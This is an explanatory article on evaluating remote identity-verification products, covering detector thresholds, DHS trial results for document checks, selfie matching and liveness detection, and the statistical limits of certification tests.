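False alarms put pressure on a system's owner because honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose a service receives 10,000 applications a day, ten of them from attackers (again, the figures are invented). At a strict setting, the detector flags 5% of honest applicants and misses 5% of attacks, so it stops about 500 honest people a day and misses one attack every two days. At a looser setting, it flags 1% and misses 20%, so it stops about 100 honest people and misses two attacks a day. The owner will quickly notice the drop in complaints but may not learn about the extra attacks for months, if ever.

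The pressure to loosen the threshold is greater when a detector works badly in poor light. The owner has to loosen it to keep false alarms low in a dim room, and the detector then misses more attacks in good light too. Howard and colleagues give this as a reason to choose a detector that performs consistently over one that does as well only in good light.

### The Homeland Security trials

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has sponsored two large trials of commercial identity-checking software at a test facility in Maryland. The first was the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). The second, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar from Microblink, which sells document checks. Both trials tested document checks, selfie matching and attack detection separately.

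| Track | First trial (RIVTD) | Second trial (RIVR) |
|---|---|---|
| Document checks | 12 systems; 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake cards | 7 systems |
| Selfie matching | 16 systems; 1,633 volunteers | 16 systems; 1,632 volunteers |
| Attack detection | 6 active and 15 passive systems; 660 volunteers | 6 active and 12 passive systems; 645 volunteers |

Active systems ask the user to do something, such as turn their head. The published results refer to vendors by alias. Several vendors with good results have identified themselves, but a buyer usually can't learn who did badly.

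Document checks gave the worst results. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, DHS never released detailed results from the first trial but recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven systems in the second trial met the required limits for both accepting fake cards and rejecting genuine ones. Another system rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was over three times as likely to accept a fake card as a genuine one.

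Microblink says its product accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine cards, which fits the description of the best system. Accounts differ on which cards were tested. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink refers to more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. The number of states matters because accuracy in the first trial depended on which state had issued the card.

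Selfie matching, tested in the second trial, went better. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* lists the trial's minimum thresholds and its stricter goals. To meet the goals, a system had to wrongly reject no more than 1% of genuine pairs, fail to process no more than 1% of selfies or document photos, and have an FMR of no more than 0.01%. The minimum thresholds were five times looser. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals. Three systems rejected more than half of genuine pairs.

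In the first trial, the worst system matched nobody, and 55% of all errors came from extracting the face from the document rather than comparing it with the selfie. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* says rotated images were a common cause.

Most of these comparisons used random people as impostors, but a thief can choose a card belonging to someone similar. When the second trial compared people of similar age, sex and race, the median system's FMR was 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate. The first trial found a tenfold increase.

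The number of comparisons can make these rates look more precise than they are. Paravision reports 26 false matches in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons. Comparing every volunteer's selfies from three phones with everyone else's card would give almost exactly that many comparisons. If DHS did this, one pair of lookalikes could cause six false matches, because each person's three selfies could match the other's card. All 26 false matches could then come from only five pairs of people.

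### Which systems caught the attacks

Attack detection varied widely between systems in both trials. In the first trial, active systems accepted genuine users between 41% and 94% of the time, with a median of 85%. These systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people. The median passive system made no errors on genuine users, and the worst accepted 62% of them. Testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped all of them, but one system missed 88% of the attacks that used prints or screens.

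Paravision (2026) describes three classes of attack in the second trial: cheap prints and screen replays, masks or cut-out photographs that take moderate effort, and attacks that need specialised or costly equipment. Only two of the 18 systems met every threshold. Paravision's passive system missed 1.7% of attacks, flagged about 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that an active system from IDEMIA missed 3.3% of attacks, flagged 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but flagged about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. An owner worried mainly about fraud might reasonably prefer it to either of the two that passed.

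Eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for genuine users, but only one met the threshold for attacks. Vendors tuning their products to avoid complaints could explain this, though the results don't establish the reason. Biometric Update says that two other passive systems came close on attacks. But Paravision says the next-best passive system missed about 14% of attacks, eight times as many as its own, so those two may not have been very close.

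The two trials used different products and perhaps different attacks, so they can't show whether detectors improved between them.

### One weak check can be enough

DHS tested the three checks separately, so its results don't show how often an attacker would get past a complete product. Multiplying the three miss rates would usually underestimate this, because many attacks don't have to get past all three checks.

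| Attack | Checks that might stop it |
|---|---|
| Forged card with the attacker's own photograph | Document check |
| Stolen genuine card and a mask of its owner | Attack detector and matcher |
| Genuine card of someone who looks similar | Matcher |

Someone with a forged card shows the camera their own live face, which matches the photograph on the card. Suppose a service uses the document check that accepted 13.8% of fakes, a matcher that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users, and a mask detector that wrongly rejects 5%. About 13% of forgers would get through (0.138 × 0.99 × 0.95), and a better mask detector wouldn't stop any of them. Fatima and colleagues suggest checking applications against an authoritative source, such as driving licence records, where possible, which could expose a forged card whose details don't match any record.

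A thief who uses stolen cards from lookalikes is more likely to succeed with more cards to try. The vendor Shufti says it had 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a thief with one card from a similar person would almost certainly fail. With 1,000 such cards, the chance that at least one matches would be about 18%, if the comparisons were independent. The cards in effect form a gallery, and the chance of a false match grows with its size, as it does in a police search.

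### What a certificate shows

Vendors can also pay for a certification test. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, uses accredited independent laboratories to certify selfie matching, according to its *Face Verification*. Independent testing is better evidence than a vendor's own claim, but a laboratory has time for only a limited number of attempts. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 that used 150 fake and 50 genuine samples from six people.

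Suppose a laboratory makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1%. If 20 vendors each submitted a detector that missed 1% of attacks, about one of them would get a perfect score by luck. More generally, the highest rate compatible with no successes in n attempts is

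$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts with no success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. A detector that flags none of 50 genuine samples could still flag 5.8% of genuine users.

These limits also assume that every attempt provides new information. If the 300 attempts consist of 50 attempts with each of six types of attack, the limit for any one type is 5.8%. If the laboratory instead shows each of ten masks 30 times, and a given mask either always works or never does, the 300 attempts provide only ten independent results. A system that rejects every attempt could then still let through 26% of such masks.

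Repeating the listed attacks, however many times, can't measure the success rate of an attack that isn't on the list. A presentation attack test also doesn't cover injected video.

To judge a claim that a product stopped every attack, a buyer needs to know how many attempts the laboratory made, how many different masks and prints it used, and which phones it tested them on. The buyer also needs the false alarm rate at the same setting.
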